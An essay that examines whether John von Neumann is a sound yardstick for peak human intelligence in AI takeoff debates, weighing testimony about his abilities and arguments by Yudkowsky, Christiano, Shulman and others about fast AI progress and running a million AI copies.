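# John von Neumann as the measure of peak human intelligence in debates about AI

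## What is known about von Neumann's abilities

John von Neumann (1903–1957) was a Hungarian-American mathematician who also did lasting work in physics, economics and computing. People who argue about advanced artificial intelligence use his name for the upper end of human ability. They ask what a machine thirty times as capable as von Neumann could do, or what would happen if a company ran a million copies of him. The comparison is older than the AI debate. *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), published in Life magazine that February, quoted the physicist Hans Bethe, who had wondered whether such a brain "does not indicate a species superior to that of man". In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander called von Neumann "maybe the smartest man who ever lived" in *Book Review*, an essay on Ananyo Bhattacharya's biography *The Man from the Future*. Einstein is sometimes used in the same way.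 *My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008) presents a scale of intelligence on which the village idiot and Einstein stand almost side by side.

Arguments of this kind need a best human to measure machines against. In 1964 the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of "any man however clever". *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) reprints and discusses the passage. Good pointed out that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. Writers now use the word superintelligence for a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. In an intelligence explosion, the process Good had in mind, AI improves AI and each improvement helps bring about the next. Takeoff is the passage from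 roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and "fast" and "slow" describe how long it takes. Smith (2026) writes in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that almost every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco centres on an event of this sort.

Good did not say who the cleverest man was. People have since used von Neumann as the example, and whether he is a suitable one depends on what he could do.

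### Life and work

Von Neumann grew up in a wealthy Jewish family in Budapest, moved to Princeton in 1930, and was a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study from 1933 until his death. At twenty he published the definition of ordinal numbers (numbers that mark positions in a sequence, even an infinite one) that mathematicians still use. He gave the new quantum mechanics a rigorous form, in which a point in a Hilbert space, which may have infinitely many dimensions, represents the state of a physical system. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, Bochner (1958) judged von Neumann's masterwork to be the theory of operator algebras, part of which he wrote with F. J. Murray. In 1928 he proved the minimax theorem, which states that in a large class of two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player has a strategy that caps the expected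 loss at a fixed value, whatever the opponent does. This work grew into the book on game theory that he published with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. He worked on the implosion method for the atomic bomb, built a computer at the Institute, and advised the American government on the hydrogen bomb and missiles. The mathematician Paul Halmos, once his assistant, counted more than 150 papers, with about 60 in pure mathematics, 60 in applied mathematics and 20 in physics.

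### Why an IQ would not settle it

Von Neumann has no known IQ score. In *What Was John von Neumann's IQ?*, Warne, a psychologist whose company sells an IQ test, found no record that von Neumann ever took any IQ test, and reports that von Neumann's main biographers, Norman Macrae and Bhattacharya, mention none. Websites give him an IQ of 180, 190 or 200, but people inferred these numbers from his fame after his death.

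A genuine IQ score would not be much use either, because it only ranks a person against other people. Test makers give a test to a sample of the population, rank the results, and convert each rank into a score so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation (SD, the usual unit of spread in a population) is 15. An IQ of 145, three SD above average, therefore places someone above all but about one person in 740. Ratios between scores are meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If test makers had set the average at 500 and the SD at 100, someone six SD above average would score 1,100, or 2.2 times the average. On the usual scale, the same person scores 190, or 1.9 times the average.

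What the scale does give is rarity, on the assumption that scores follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve all the way out:

| Distance above average | IQ | Share of people above it | Expected number among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 SD | 160 | 1 in 31,600 | 253,000 |
| 5 SD | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| 6 SD | 190 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |

Nobody has checked whether intelligence follows the normal curve at the far end, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Warne explains that modern tests typically stop at about 160 because their samples include too few people above that score for comparison. Even if the curve holds, it shows only that a person six standard deviations above the mean is about 32,000 times rarer than a person at four, not how much more that person can do.

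Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, goes further and argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. The facts about IQ are not enough to establish this claim. One can count and compare problems solved per hour or theorems proved. But a writer who predicts a machine ten times as intelligent as von Neumann should say which quantity would be ten times as large, and it cannot be IQ.

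### Who saw what

The remaining evidence is testimony, which varies greatly in quality. The best is in Halmos's *The Legend of John von Neumann* (1973). Halmos remembered a lecture in which von Neumann classified rings of operators as finite or infinite and as discrete or continuous, then paused to ask whether all four combinations occur. Many in the audience had been learning the subject from him for some time. They needed about two seconds to check each case, and about ten in all with some fumbling. Von Neumann said yes after two seconds and was two sentences further on before they caught up.

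By this rough first-hand measurement, von Neumann was about five times as fast as trained mathematicians at an easy check in a subject he had largely created. Halmos also once saw him fail to recognize a diagram that most graduate students knew. Some colleagues were looking at a rectangle with arrows along its sides, the standard way to draw a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), and von Neumann had to ask what it was. Halmos names number theory and algebraic topology as the largest gaps in von Neumann's knowledge.

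Others who knew him also described his speed. George Pólya, who taught him, called him the only student he was ever afraid of, because if Pólya mentioned an unsolved problem in a lecture, von Neumann was likely to bring him the solution on a slip of paper as soon as the lecture ended. Bochner attributed his effectiveness largely to "mental manipulatory quickness". A member of the Institute told Blair that von Neumann either solved a problem right away or not at all, and that he lost interest if it took too long and bored him. Blair adds, however, that problems he cared about, such as game theory, held his interest for much longer.

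Some popular stories about von Neumann are less reliable because they have been retold many times. In one, a joker works out a calculation in advance, brings it to von Neumann, and calls out each intermediate answer just before von Neumann reaches it. In Blair's version, a friend prepares for a week and plays the joke at a party. In Halmos's version, published sixteen years later, the joker is a young scientist at the army's Aberdeen Proving Ground, and the answers are 2.31, 7.49 and 11.06. Something like this probably happened, but at least one version has gained details in the retelling. Halmos also says that von Neumann beat his own new computer in a race to answer a question such as which is the smallest power of 2 whose fourth digit from the right is 7. The answer is 2,097,152, which is eleven doublings after 1,024. People who work with binary numbers come to know many of these powers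 by heart, so if the real question was of this kind, the race tested memory as much as thought.

The most famous story about von Neumann's memory comes from Herman Goldstine, who worked with him on computers. Goldstine wrote in 1972 that, as far as he could tell, von Neumann could quote a book or article word for word after one reading, even years later. The test he described covered only part of one book. When Goldstine asked how *A Tale of Two Cities* begins, von Neumann recited the first chapter and kept going until Goldstine stopped him after ten or fifteen minutes.

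No source names a witness to von Neumann's childhood feats. Blair stated as fact that von Neumann could divide two eight-digit numbers in his head at six, and that by eight he had mastered calculus and could memorise a column of the telephone book on sight. Halmos repeated all three claims, with the same ages for the division and calculus but no age for the telephone book, and warned that many of the stories he was telling were "undocumented and unverifiable". Later writers tended to leave out the warning. Even Warne, who rejects the invented IQ scores, repeats the division and telephone book stories as true.

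### Hoel and Alexander on the legends

In December 2025 the neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel published a long attack on these stories. He accepted that von Neumann was one of the great geniuses of the twentieth century, but objected to people using the legends as evidence that genius is almost entirely inborn. He argued that von Neumann had perhaps the best education anyone has ever had, deliberately memorised certain texts, and owes his superhuman reputation to authors who misread their sources. Alexander had repeated several of the stories in his *Book Review*, though he acknowledged that some sounded like urban legends. He answered Hoel point by point, and Hoel replied.

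Hoel and Alexander disagreed most sharply about the story that von Neumann could divide eight-digit numbers as a child. Hoel traced it to a 2007 popular book, which he thought had garbled a line in Macrae's 1992 biography about the adult von Neumann multiplying such numbers. Alexander correctly objected that the story was already in Halmos, and Blair had published it even earlier, in 1957. Hoel was also wrong to blame a 1993 book for turning Halmos's telephone-book story into a childhood feat, because Blair had already said von Neumann did it at eight.

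The story's early source does not make it reliable, and Hoel has the better case for doubting that von Neumann could do such calculations in his head at six. Macrae describes the grandfather, Jakab Kann, multiplying enormous numbers in his head while the six-year-old laboriously checked the results with pencil and paper. It would be odd for the boy to check them that way if he could have done the multiplication in his head.

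On the Dickens recital, Hoel relied on Macrae's report that von Neumann read selected books with great concentration to get the feel of a language, and so remembered the passages he chose. Hoel concluded that Goldstine had happened to test him on a text he had learned years before. Alexander replied that Macrae mentions Dickens only because of Goldstine's story, and that there is no evidence that it was the only English book von Neumann had learned. That seems right, but Macrae's account does contradict Goldstine's larger claim that von Neumann could recall a text perfectly after one reading. Alexander himself said he did not believe von Neumann had memorised every book he read. Hoel later added a story about the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, who spent an afternoon with von Neumann on a difficult proof. Von Neumann kept asking Mandelbrot to take notes. Mandelbrot relied on his memory instead,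 had forgotten the key steps by morning, and had never seen a man as angry as von Neumann was. Someone with total recall would hardly have needed the notes. It is still remarkable that von Neumann recited about a dozen pages word for word at around the age of fifty.

Hoel and Alexander were each right about roughly half of the smaller points. Hoel suggested that Goldstine could not have known that the young von Neumann joked with his father in classical Greek, but Alexander pointed out that Goldstine names von Neumann himself as his source. The story may still be false, since von Neumann liked a joke and his family denied it. According to the wife of the mathematician Gábor Szegő, her husband came home in tears of wonder after first meeting von Neumann, his new pupil. Hoel did not dispute the tears, but he showed that Szegő was away at the war in 1915–16, when Macrae has the lessons begin,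 so von Neumann was probably about fifteen and had already had years of tuition. Alexander was right about Macrae's phrase "no sort of photographic memory", which comes from a passage about faces and shapes, and Hoel later lengthened the quotation to show the context.

The role of tutoring, which mattered most to Hoel, remained unresolved. Hoel is right that von Neumann had extensive tutoring. Governesses and home teachers taught him until he was ten, and then László Rátz, a famous schoolteacher, arranged private lessons from university mathematicians. One of them, Michael Fekete, taught him for about eight years and co-wrote his first paper. Alexander answered that rich families elsewhere also hired tutors, that people call the Budapest schools superb mainly because of their graduates, and that Hungary's mathematics competitions have continued since 1950 without producing another such generation.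 Halmos gives Alexander some support by remarking that von Neumann stood out even in the city and time that produced the physicists Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller. Von Neumann's life alone cannot show how much of his ability came from teaching and how much was innate.

### Fast or deep

The good witnesses agree on von Neumann's speed, but Halmos did not think it was what made him great. He called the quickness and the memory "ephemeral", and expected them to matter no more to future mathematics than an athlete's prowess a century ago matters to sport today. He credited von Neumann's clarity instead, a gift for finding the few basic properties from which everything else in a subject follows. He contrasted von Neumann, who "saw things clearly and logically", with the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who "saw things deeply but intuitively". Von Neumann admired, and in Halmos's view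 perhaps envied, people with flashes of irrational intuition.

Wigner, a friend of von Neumann's from their schooldays, also knew Einstein. In his memoirs, published when he was about ninety, he wrote that no one he had known had a mind as quick and acute as von Neumann's, but that Einstein's understanding was deeper and his mind more penetrating and original. Bochner also considered von Neumann less original in physics than some of his peers, writing that he "did not originate a basic verity as several of his contemporaries" had done. He thought some other specialists could have done everything in von Neumann's celebrated theory of unbounded operators. One of those specialists, Frigyes Riesz, asked somewhat plaintively in print what he himself had been doing all those years.

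In much of his work, von Neumann did start from someone else's idea and see almost at once how to use it. Bernard Koopman remarked in 1931 that an old question in statistical mechanics could be restated in terms of Hilbert space, and von Neumann soon proved what is now called the mean ergodic theorem. He saw Alfréd Haar's new measure on groups before publication and used it to settle a special case of one of David Hilbert's famous problems; his paper follows Haar's in the same journal issue. The standard computer design bears his name because Goldstine circulated a report listing von Neumann as sole author, although J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly had already worked out much of the plan and shared it with him. Game theory also had forerunners, but there he went much further beyond the earlier work.

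Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about brains and AI, thinks von Neumann was an ordinary sort of genius who could also calculate like a machine. In his view, this skill was a great advantage when scientists had no fast computers or mathematical software, would be a smaller one today, and made people overrate von Neumann's other abilities. The stories about von Neumann fit this explanation surprisingly well. Many of the best are about arithmetic, and Blair reported that before von Neumann arrived at Los Alamos and other wartime sites, scientists lined up their problems "like ducks in a shooting gallery". But quick arithmetic does not produce the minimax theorem or the operator algebras, so Cannell's explanation is a better reason to discount the awe of von Neumann's colleagues than to discount his achievements.

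Some people in the AI debate would rather measure machines against Alexander Grothendieck (1928–2014), who rebuilt algebraic geometry on far more abstract foundations. Grothendieck worked out a version of measure theory alone as a teenager, and tended to solve a problem by constructing a general theory in which it became easy. His admirers think a mind of that kind is a better guide to what an alien intelligence might be like. Defenders of von Neumann, the usual choice, reply that he ranged more widely and that his work on computers and bombs changed the world outside mathematics. The two are hard to rank on a single scale. Grothendieck was bad at calculation, and is said to have given 57, which is 3 times 19, as an example of a prime number. Von Neumann would not have made that mistake, but algebraic geometry belongs to the part of mathematics into which, according to Bochner, he "ventured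 rarely, if at all".

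## What the gap between an average person and von Neumann says about AI progress

Whatever set von Neumann apart, he managed it with a human brain, on the same plan as everyone else's and, as far as anyone knows, of about the usual size. Some people take this as a clue to how AI will develop. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human brains are nearly alike in size and design.
2. Von Neumann nevertheless achieved vastly more than an average person.
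3. So a small change to a mind can greatly increase what it achieves.
4. AI developers can find and make changes of that size quickly.
5. So AI may pass from average human ability to genius in a short time.

People who use the argument rarely state its fourth premise, and most of the disagreement is about it. Two fully developed brains can look almost the same even if the difference between them would be very hard to engineer.

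### The village idiot and Einstein

The best-known source of the argument is the scale of intelligence that Yudkowsky drew in 2008. He wrote that in everyday life the scale seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. He redrew it with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, and a line continuing far to the right. He placed the two humans close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and their genes may differ by a few "engine tweaks", while a chimpanzee's brain is much further from either. On this scale, an AI that has reached the bottom of the human range is already close to the top of that range.

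The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless. He had always imagined things like a Jupiter-sized computer at the right-hand end, though he admitted that he got these from science fiction and that fiction is not evidence.

The two men may have had different quantities in mind. One early reader of the essay distinguished the effort it takes to design a mind from what the mind can then do. Evolution took millions of years to get from the ancestors we share with chimpanzees to humans, and nothing comparable separates the village idiot from Einstein, so the two are close in design effort. They may be very far apart in what they can do, and Yudkowsky granted that his picture was less obvious by that measure. The von Neumann argument depends on both measures. Its premises are a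 tiny gap in design and a huge gap in achievement, and its conclusion is that large gains in achievement take little extra design effort.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) used von Neumann to examine how much brain size matters. He wrote that von Neumann did not seem to need a brain even twice as large as the average, yet produced far more than twice as much science. Yudkowsky took this as evidence against the argument, which he had heard people make, that every further step in intelligence requires multiplying the hardware. But he did not think it showed enormous returns from slightly larger brains. Some people already have brains 25% larger than others, so an increase of that size cannot automatically produce superintelligence. He thought other factors probably made the difference.

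Carl Shulman, who has spent years researching how an intelligence explosion might unfold, gave figures that support this in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He said that in large brain-scan studies, the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability is 0.25 to 0.3, and that one standard deviation of brain size is about 10%. He put a doubling of brain size at about eight standard deviations, which at a correlation of 0.25 would raise ability by only two. At that rate, someone six standard deviations above average in ability would need a brain more than three times the normal size.

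### How a small edge can produce a large output

The second premise is about achievement, which can exaggerate differences in ability. Scientists get credit for solving open problems, and a problem usually stays open because everyone who has tried it has failed. Suppose a field has 1,000 open problems, spread evenly in difficulty from 100 to 110 on some scale, and everyone in the field can solve problems up to a difficulty of 100. A newcomer who can solve problems up to 101 is only 1% better, but will solve a hundred of them while the others solve none, and so will seem far more capable.

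In mathematics and theoretical physics, people below a certain threshold of ability may contribute almost nothing new, whereas someone half as strong can still carry half as much water to a fire. This helps explain how von Neumann could outproduce very able colleagues by so much. It also favours fast progress, because an AI only slightly better than von Neumann might outproduce him as thoroughly as he outproduced others, at least until it had used up the problems just beyond his reach.

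Real science is messier than this model, partly because people differ in their tools as well as their ability. The physicist Richard Feynman said he got a great reputation for doing integrals because he had taught himself a method that universities seldom taught, and others came to him only after trying everything they knew. Timing matters too, since von Neumann worked when quantum mechanics and computing were new. Counting his discoveries also overstates his lead where someone else would soon have made them. Bochner, for example, thought other specialists could have developed the theory of unbounded operators.

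The model also leaves open the main question of how much work it would take to get an AI from an average person's level to von Neumann's. He could be described as slightly more intelligent, with output rising steeply with intelligence, or as enormously more intelligent, with output rising in proportion. Without an independent unit of intelligence, these are two descriptions of the same facts, and neither can be used to estimate the work required.

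### Christiano's reply

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasoned that someone will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI before anyone builds the very powerful one, and that the worse version will already change the world. He thought the best counterargument was that chimpanzees make almost no technology, though their brains are only about three times smaller than ours. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for making technology, whereas AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful at every stage, so usefulness should rise more smoothly.

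Yudkowsky was not persuaded by the essay when he debated it with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He argued that evolution had added fairly few genes to a chimpanzee-like animal, and the result was a creature that could eventually build nuclear plants. To him, this showed that there are places in the space of possible minds where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability", whatever evolution was selecting for.

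In 2018 a reader put a stronger version of the chimpanzee argument to Christiano. The reader said that people with an IQ of 100 have brains roughly the same size as von Neumann's but are much worse at making technology. Christiano conceded that his point about evolution was a bit weaker here, because evolution came closer to selecting for technological ability in humans than in chimpanzees. His main reply was that the inference depends on why people differ.

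One possibility is mutational load, the stock of slightly harmful mutations that each person carries. New mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes the most harmful ones fastest. A mutation that arises at a rate *u* per generation and reduces its carriers' number of offspring by a fraction *s* settles at a frequency of about *u*/*s*, so a mutation half as harmful ends up twice as common. Shulman told Patel that if malaria killed more of our ancestors than slightly poorer thinking did, selection would first remove the mutations that weakened resistance to malaria, and many that slightly impaired the brain would remain.

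If an average person falls short of von Neumann mainly because more small things have gone wrong, the gap is weak evidence of how hard it is to improve an AI. Christiano pointed out that defects can produce any level of ability between the human peak and a coma. Where people fall in that range depends mostly on how strongly selection favoured intelligence.

*The range of human intelligence*, from AI Impacts, the research group Katja Grace co-founded, makes the same case with a comparison to machinery. Breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. A brain-dead person's brain often has much the same architecture as a healthy one, yet nobody would say that an AI equal to the first is nearly equal to the second. Other explanations of human differences would tell us more about AI progress.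 For instance, if people became much smarter just by using more energy to think, that would suggest that AI developers could gain a lot by making their systems bigger.

This is a good objection to the inference, but it does not show that AI will cross the gap slowly. An AI of average human ability might have a fundamentally weaker design than von Neumann's brain and take decades to improve. It might also have a strong design with a few serious faults that engineers could fix in a month. We could not determine which is true from evidence that people differ because of mutations.

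Christiano also considered the possibility of trade-offs between abilities. For example, a brain that was unusually good at abstract problems might be worse at something else that mattered to our ancestors. The size of the gap would then reflect how much of one ability humans lose when they gain in another. It would be relevant to AI only if what was lost had a counterpart in AI that developers can measure, such as computing power.

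He rejected the idea that people all use their brains well and differ in ability mainly because of brain size. The differences in ability are far too large for that, and people vary in too many other ways. He thought brain size and ability were more likely correlated because selection for intelligence had been stronger in some lines of descent than in others.

None of these explanations covers teaching, which Hoel thought very important in von Neumann's case. If von Neumann owed much of his advantage to his tutors, part of the gap came from training, not from small differences between brains. That might even help the argument for fast progress, since a developer who found a much better way to train one AI could use it on the next.

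### Running speeds and a factor of two

Christiano then tried to put numbers on the gap by comparing intelligence with running. He looked up the finishing times for a half-marathon and found that one standard deviation was a little over 10% of the total time. Four such steps make a runner about 50% faster. So he asked how long engineers would need for the same improvement in a machine, if getting from a normal person to von Neumann were as hard as making a car go 50% faster. The history of the land speed record gives an answer:

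| Year | Record (mph) | Years since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 1898 | 40 | – |
| 1899 | 60 | 1 |
| 1904 | 90 | 5 |
| 1922 | 135 | 18 |
| 1927 | 200 | 5 |
| 1935 | 300 | 8 |
| 1964 | 450 | 29 |

Christiano had expected the steps to be much further apart. If a typical step took about eight years, and information technology improves ten times as fast as cars did, AI would go from an average person's level to von Neumann's in about ten months. That is closer to what his opponents believed. He said that the analogy now seemed to undermine his own point and that the exercise was turning into a parody of itself.

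Two details of the estimate are easy to dispute, but correcting either would lengthen it by less than a factor of two. In another set of race results the spread was wider, and von Neumann's counterpart would have been about twice as fast as the average runner. Four standard deviations is also too few for von Neumann, because people that far above average are not especially rare. At six, his counterpart would be about 77% faster than the average runner. The serious weakness is that nobody has any reason to think a standard deviation of intelligence represents as much progress for an AI developer as a standard deviation of running speed does for a car maker.

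Christiano ended with a rough limit on how much the gap should change anyone's mind. By Bayes' rule, evidence favours one hypothesis over another by the ratio of the probabilities they give it. Here the evidence is that people are spread over a large part of the possible range of ability. Christiano guessed that this is true of about half of human abilities, so we would have an even chance of seeing it without fast AI progress. Even if fast progress made it certain, the evidence would favour fast progress by 1 to 0.5, or a factor of two.

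Someone who initially gave a fast takeoff a one-in-three chance, or odds of 1 to 2, could therefore move to even odds at most. Christiano still gave it about a one-in-three chance when Alexander wrote *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). The limit on this update depends on a guess about what share of abilities are spread so widely. If the share were a quarter, the odds could rise by a factor of four instead of two. Christiano was also cautious because machines had taken a long time to cross the human range in chess and explicit calculation. Anyone who treats the von Neumann gap as strong evidence has to explain why the gap is misleading in those cases.

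### How much room there is above von Neumann

If von Neumann was close to the best that any mind can be, an AI that quickly reached his level might still stop not far beyond it. But in 2014 the physicist Stephen Hsu estimated that a person with the best possible human genome would be about 100 standard deviations above average, with an IQ of more than 1,000.

Suppose that intelligence depends on 10,000 genetic variants, that each is independently as likely to be the better version as the worse, like a coin toss, and that every better version adds the same small amount. An average person has 5,000 of the better versions, and the standard deviation is half the square root of 10,000, or 50. Someone with all 10,000 would be 5,000 above the average, or 100 standard deviations. Von Neumann, at six standard deviations above the average, would have had only 5,300.

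The weakest assumption is that the effects keep adding up. Geneticists find that they add up fairly well in the combinations that occur in real people, but those are all close to the average. Height also depends on thousands of variants, and its standard deviation in men is about 7 centimetres, so the same calculation produces a man nearly nine metres tall, whom no human skeleton could support. Variants that help the brain may also harm other parts of the body, and an IQ of 1,000 has no meaning, since IQ is only a ranking. Hsu accepted that last point but held that such a person would still be far more able than anyone who has ever lived. His best evidence is that breeders have pushed many traits in crops and farm animals far outside their original range. Even if Hsu was wrong by a factor of ten, von Neumann was nowhere near the limit for a human brain.

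Mutational load is another reason to think human intelligence could exceed von Neumann's. If harmful mutations explain most of the difference in intelligence between people, he must have carried many himself, and a person with none would surpass him. The limit for AI is a separate question, because an AI need not share the brain's design.

In his account of primate evolution, Shulman drew on the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who counted the neurons in many species and described the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. Humans have brains more than three times as large as a chimpanzee's and a longer childhood in which to learn. Most animals are too likely to die young for a long childhood to be worthwhile. In Shulman's example, a small animal with an even chance of dying every few months would cut its chance of reaching adulthood about a thousandfold by stretching its childhood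 from three months to thirty. Humans lived longer, and language and technology gave them more to learn, so they kept benefiting from larger brains. AI developers face no comparable penalty for longer training, because the cost of a training run grows roughly in proportion to its length. Shulman therefore expected AI to keep improving with scale. He thought that AIs would become superintelligent through more training, greater speed and the ability to copy themselves, even without a better kind of thinking, and he did not assume that human brains run very inefficient software.

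Cannell also believes that humans are mostly scaled-up primates, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In his view, human brains became about three times as large as those of chimpanzees and had perhaps twice as long to learn, but the underlying algorithms changed little. The results were dramatic because these changes made language possible, which let people build on what earlier generations had learned, and he thinks that can happen only once. He accepted a summary of his position according to which tripling the computing power of a human-level AI, even with a great deal of research into better algorithms, would not in practice produce anything worth thirty von Neumanns.

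Yudkowsky had addressed this kind of argument in 2013. He agreed that the gap between humans and chimpanzees partly reflects our numbers and our ability to share knowledge, and so exaggerates what a single human brain can do. But he doubted that humans had exhausted the gains from sharing knowledge. People pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, whereas AIs might transfer them whole, like thousands of telepathic Einsteins. He considered the objection that the first bit of sharing may be worth more than all the rest, but noted that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did. He was willing to believe that our ancestors had crossed one-time thresholds, but was extremely sceptical that no more remained.

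Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on this point. Cannell may well be right about how humans got ahead of chimpanzees, but explaining one large gain does not show that there are no others. Yudkowsky has not shown that another is near, and he acknowledged that records of past growth can hardly settle the matter.

It is unclear what would count as matching thirty von Neumanns. The researcher who summarized Cannell's position suggested several tests, including whether one superintelligence could do as much as thirty von Neumanns on their own, and whether it could help a community of a thousand scientists as much as thirty von Neumanns would. A machine could pass one of these tests and fail the other, because thirty geniuses would often work on the same problems as each other and as the thousand scientists.

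## What a million copies of von Neumann could do

A million AIs, each as capable as von Neumann, could change the world even if none were smarter than he was. A company that had built one such AI could run as many copies as its computers would hold, perhaps much faster than a human thinks. The argument therefore depends on how much a huge number of people like von Neumann would get done, rather than on how far intelligence can rise above his.

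An early version of this idea appears in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, in a scenario where AI disappoints. Engineers build an AI at von Neumann's level, but it does less interesting work than he did because the easy discoveries have already been made. Millions of copies "only accomplish logarithmically more work than one von Neumann", nobody finds them worth their cost, and life continues much as before.

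Others have used the image to argue the opposite. In *Why do people think intelligence will be easy*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter imagined billions of von Neumanns who could clone themselves instantly and think much faster than people. Even *Artificial general intelligence is here and it's useless*, a sceptical essay, considers the argument that a few million average artificial people would not help the world much, but a few dozen von Neumanns would.

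Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, used a similar phrase, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He meant millions of copies of one AI, smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. Amodei predicted that they could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. That is a speed-up of about tenfold, which is far less than proportional to the number of copies.

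### Quality, copies and speed

A reader of *Artificial general intelligence is here and it's useless* replied, echoing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that artificial minds could differ from ours in speed, organization or quality. People who talk about a million von Neumanns specify the quality and number of the minds but often not their speed, which matters a good deal. A million copies working at human speed do a million days of thinking in one day, and so does one copy working a million times as fast. But the fast copy has the equivalent of about 2,700 years to build each thought on the last, while the slow copies have one day each.

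Yudkowsky calls this resource "serial causal depth". Nobody could invent the transistor until someone had discovered electricity, and more inventors would not have removed the wait. Neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most about a hundred sequential steps, however many neurons take part. A 2013 processor could run about 10<sup>14</sup> sequential steps in a day. Yudkowsky therefore expected extremely fast thinking to arrive at some point. But he doubted that faster hardware would keep driving an intelligence explosion, because the serial speed of processors had barely risen since 2004.

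A larger group can only partly make up for less able members. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against a World Team of more than fifty thousand people. About five thousand voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated them. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky took this as a sign of how badly human groups combine their abilities, then learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakened the evidence substantially. Most of the team were also weak players. A team of a million Kasparovs would all have been strong, but it might not have played much better than a small team of them, since they would all have been looking for the same move.

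### Cost, retraining and sameness

In the LessWrong thread, the person who asked the original question objected that talk of billions of von Neumanns left out the economics. Each copy costs something to run, and more to retrain for another job. Human groups do well because their members specialise, so a group of identical von Neumanns would not be very useful until some had retrained for different jobs.

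The commenter answered the first point by estimating the cost from how much computation a brain does and the price of chips, and expected an AI to be cheaper than a human employee very soon after anyone could build one. Estimates of the computation needed differ enormously. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) argues that 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second would be more than enough. It gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023 could run a von Neumann-level AI at human speed, once developers had spent a few years making it efficient. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had a median estimate of 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>, for an AI that had to meet a much lower standard. A company with enough computers for a million copies on the first estimate could run only about 330 on the second.

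One estimate of a million copies starts from the computers that trained the AI, because training takes far more computing than running a copy. Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on about 24,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Each can generate about 2,000 tokens, or word fragments, per second. If a copy needs 40 tokens per second to work at a useful pace, each chip can run 50 copies and the whole cluster 1.2 million. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* estimates that the computers that trained the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

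Llama 3 is less capable than von Neumann, however, and a more capable AI might run out of memory before processing power, because each copy has to store its own train of thought. If the AI had 100 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each copy's working memory took up 1% as much space as the model, a million copies would need around ten million chips.

On retraining, the commenter answered that von Neumann did not know SQL, a database language invented after his death, but would have learned it very quickly. In this view, intelligence is mainly the ability to work out how to do things one does not yet know how to do. A von Neumann who wanted to build a chemical factory could make a dozen copies of himself and send one to learn chemical engineering, another accounting and a third industrial automation. Somebody would probably already be selling a copy that knew accounting.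 *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that each person takes decades to raise and train, whereas a developer can copy a trained AI at once.

This is a good answer if AIs can learn on the job as people do, which present systems do badly. 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), reported a discussion with Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten. O'Neill said that when developers keep updating a model for one firm or task, it begins to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates by some common methods. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, does less damage but also adds little new knowledge. A copy of von Neumann would be worth retraining because of its general ability, so losing that ability is a serious drawback. The two people in the thread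 ended up fairly close to agreement. The questioner accepted the chemical factory but expected a significant delay, and the commenter had been imagining a couple of years, not an instant change.

The commenter suggested making the copies less alike by training some new AIs with slightly different designs, but doubted that this would be necessary. I think the commenter was too quick to doubt it. If a thousand people each have an independent 60% chance of answering a question correctly, the majority will almost certainly be right, but if a thousand copies all reason in the same way, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. Von Neumann often started from other people's ideas, and a million of him might run out of them. Sameness also matters politically. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if up to five companies each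 ran a million copies of up to three AIs, there would be "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything.

The questioner also objected that the first human-level AIs would not be copies of any human, but would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. This objection has held up best. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) remarks that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot do a video editor's job.

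### Shulman's workforce

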